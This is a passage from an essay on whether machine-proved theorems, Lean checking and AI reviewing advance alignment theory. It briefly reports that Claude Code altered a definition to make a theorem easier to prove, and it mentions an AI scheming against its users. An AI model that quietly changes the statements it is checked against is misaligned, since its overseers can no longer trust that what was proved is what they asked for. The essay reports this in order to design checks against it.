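Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, answers that the right exponent is 1/4:

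C(x) ≤ 2 × n^(1/4) × Z(x)

For a sequence of a trillion symbols, this lowers the limit on the ratio from about 45,000 to 2,000. Mayer also shows that no exponent below 1/4 would work. This second result matters more to Kosoy, because her predictor would have inherited a good guarantee only if the ratio grew no faster than some power of log n. Her approach therefore can't provide that guarantee, though someone may still find a good predictor for interleaving another way.

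AI agents found the constructions and proofs. OpenAI's Codex found the first sequences that force an exponent of at least 1/6, and the first upper bound with exponent 1/4. Claude Opus found sequences that force exponents arbitrarily close to 1/4. Mayer chose the question, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and edited the main text. Agents checked nearly all the new mathematics in Lean. They also reviewed each other's work, and three of Codex's four full audits of the paper found errors, which the agents corrected.

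This is good evidence for the theorem standard. Kosoy had asked a question with an exact answer, so machines could work on it without relying on her views about AI, and she learned something from the answer that she could not have assumed. But Mayer presents the result as a contribution to online prediction, and getting from there to an aligned AI would take much more work.

### What Lean leaves to people

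Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted. This can also happen by accident in a large project. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a preprint by Hansen that *ProofStudio* (2026) cites, warns in its subtitle that checking an AI's translation in Lean doesn't guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct.

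*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, describes the problem in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost the whole paper into Lean. On the second day, the translation revealed gaps in two of the arguments, which several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But on 9 August the author compared the Lean version with the manuscript and found that two branches of the main theorem rested on extra assumptions that nobody had derived, so the proof Lean had accepted was of a slightly different theorem.

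An applicant trained as a mathematician has asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 on Manifund, a site that funds small projects, to formalize work in alignment theory (*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*). The applicant plans to write definitions and theorem statements from Wentworth, Kosoy and MIRI by hand and let AI systems supply most of the proofs. A separate program would then check that the AI had proved the statements as written. The check is meant to catch changes like one the applicant had already seen, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, altered a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

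Machine proof works best when the statement is much shorter than the proof. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, for example, and have long agreed on what it means. A theorem that an AI is aligned would have to define the user, what the user wants, and which parts of the world the AI can affect. Those definitions could easily be longer than the proof, and Lean would still accept the proof if one of them left out something important. The applicant admits that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI.

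Lean itself could also have a bug that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that this matters more now that various proposals for AI safety rely on Lean. The risk seems much smaller than that of a bad definition, because mathematicians can check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel but have no such test for whether a definition captures what they care about.

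### What theorems were a sign of

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that mathematicians have always created value by introducing new concepts, but could earn a living only from theorems. A reader's commentary, *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, explains that this worked because proving theorems used to be an excellent proxy for growth in human understanding, which is what mathematics is really about, and that AI is about to make that proxy unreliable. Bessis's position is close to Thurston's, and according to *Canonization and the Overhang* (2026), he also thinks mathematicians have always undervalued creativity, clarity and teaching.

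In alignment, this argument is strongest for theorems that people want for insight. Suppose a machine had produced an unreadable proof for MIRI that some algorithm satisfies the logical induction criterion. MIRI would still have needed someone to think of the criterion and notice how many other properties follow from it, and without a good criterion the proof would have been worth very little.

The argument is weaker for theorems that people want as guarantees. A power station operator who wants to know that a control program never opens two particular valves at once can use a proof of this without understanding it. A regret bound would be useful in the same way if its assumptions held. Machine proofs can also be readable. Mayer's rests partly on a simple fact about evenly spaced positions. In the lists 0, 7, 14, 21 and 3, 8, 13, 18, the more widely spaced list has the smaller number in the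 first two places and the larger number from then on. So when the same piece appears in a sequence at two different spacings, the wider copy can come first only near the beginning, and almost everywhere else there is something earlier to copy from.

Machines are beginning to do some of the interesting part of mathematics, which people often say will be left to humans once machines do the proving. In the summer of 2025, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, used AI agents to write a paper in three weeks that would normally have taken months. They report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that the tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. In their account people still supply the sketch, whereas Mayer's agents came up with the constructions themselves.

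Machines now write questions too. Levine says that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in a single night. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were really open, well posed, and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed started a public collection, which Levine invites mathematicians to correct and add to. A logician can settle whether a problem is well posed, but its relevance is much harder to check, so a list like this could include many irrelevant problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician who considers many unsolved problems in AI safety "substantively mathematical" but also says that mathematicians cope with heavy things by turning to "enticing little puzzles".

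Some of Levine's problems still require the solver to choose a definition. One is to work out how the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity in singular learning theory, changes as a simple network learns in stages. Between stages the network sits at a saddle, a point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The usual definition is based on the volume of low-loss parameter settings around a minimum, so it doesn't apply at a saddle. Levine suggests one replacement but leaves the solver to find the right one. A machine could prove theorems about any of several candidate definitions, but somebody would have to decide which definition is relevant to safety.

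### Carlsmith: what can people check?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes checkable from conceptual research only by how people can evaluate the results. Tasks with a score, such as making training faster, are the easiest to check. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people have to judge it by its arguments, as they do in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

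Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that resemble biology or computer science, as long as the AI isn't scheming against its users. Companies will want to automate those sciences anyway and will have to learn how to evaluate the results. He is more worried about the conceptual part, where people have a worse record of telling good work from bad.

A theorist can make a conceptual question checkable by stating it exactly, as Kosoy did, but choosing that statement is still conceptual work. Lean clearly accepts or rejects every proof, which makes it attractive for training models by reinforcement learning. No comparable signal exists for good definitions, so we should probably expect models to improve faster at proving things than at choosing what to prove.

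One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that if you ask an AI whether your theory lacks an important concept, you can usually check its answer if it names one, but not if it says nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields face the same problem, since a company that asks an AI for a better network design can't be sure it has received the best one. This is true, but the company can still use a design that is merely good, whereas a proof of safety that misses one important possibility may be worthless.

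### What theorists reported in 2026

Early in 2026, Wentworth and Lorell were trying to give a language model some task about once a day. It worked best as an improved search engine, and it could occasionally finish a technical proof by combining known facts, as it did when they were repairing their theorem in 2025. They found it almost always useless on anything new, because its answers sounded relevant but made no sense.

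Reports from later in the year are more favourable. In the summer discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant said that Claude Fable and Codex together felt superhuman and lacked only a "spark of genius", but added that the space of possible proofs is too large to search without a clever idea about where to look. Another said that the big breakthroughs were coming from strong professionals who knew which results were important. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thought that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to solving the problem. If he is right, doing the same kind of work faster won't help much.

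The models had certainly improved by the time Mayer's paper appeared in November, but that may not be the only reason Mayer's experience differed from Wentworth and Lorell's. Mayer also gave the agents a finished question, while Wentworth and Lorell often have to work out what the question is. A fairer test of the improvement would be to give today's models an unfinished problem, such as what should replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the theory of natural latents, and see whether Wentworth and Lorell find the answer useful.

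### Machines as referees

The editors of the Alignment Journal have to decide how far to trust AI with both kinds of judgement. They don't plan to ban AI. If authors or reviewers use it badly, the editors would rather change the incentives than restrict the tools.

The editors want AI to look first for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a calculation error or a failure to mention a standard objection. If this proves reliable, the system might send a paper back before any editor reads it, and the authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. The journal may also buy a longer report from a specialised AI service, at about $30 a paper. Reviewers would see it only after filing their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions. The editors also hope that language models can find suitable reviewers in fields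 that don't cite each other, which matters because the subject spans mathematics, philosophy and computer science.

The best evidence for dividing the work this way comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one AI review, at less than a dollar per review. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Only about 14 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

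A good technical check might have caught the shrinking step in Wentworth and Lorell's proof before anyone built on it. It would have helped less with Turner's power-seeking theorems, where the dispute was not about the mathematics. Deconfusion papers would gain least, because almost all their value is in the kind of significance that AI reviewers judge badly.

### Does any theorem change a design?

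One way to judge whether the theorem standard has become more or less useful for alignment is to check whether any machine-proved theorem leads people to design an AI differently, or to change their minds about which designs are safe. The number of theorems that machines prove can't settle the question. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that the money flowing into Lean will not improve AI security by default, because somebody has to direct the tools at the right problems.

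So far the effects have been modest. Mayer's theorem gives Kosoy reason not to expect a particular guarantee from one of her predictors. The gap in Critch's proof led to a more careful theorem about when programs cooperate. Neither Mayer nor Levine describes a change in how anyone trains or tests a model.

Before giving a question to a machine, theorists could make the test much clearer by writing down what they would do after each possible answer. ARC has partly done this by saying that a disproof of its no-coincidence conjecture might make it change direction. In the coin problem, a developer might likewise commit to putting the coin in random places more often if the calculated chance of moving right exceeded 1 percent, and then check whether larger networks behave as the theorem predicts. If machines made proofs easy to get for several years and no case like this appeared, the most likely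 explanation would be that theorists had chosen the wrong definitions.
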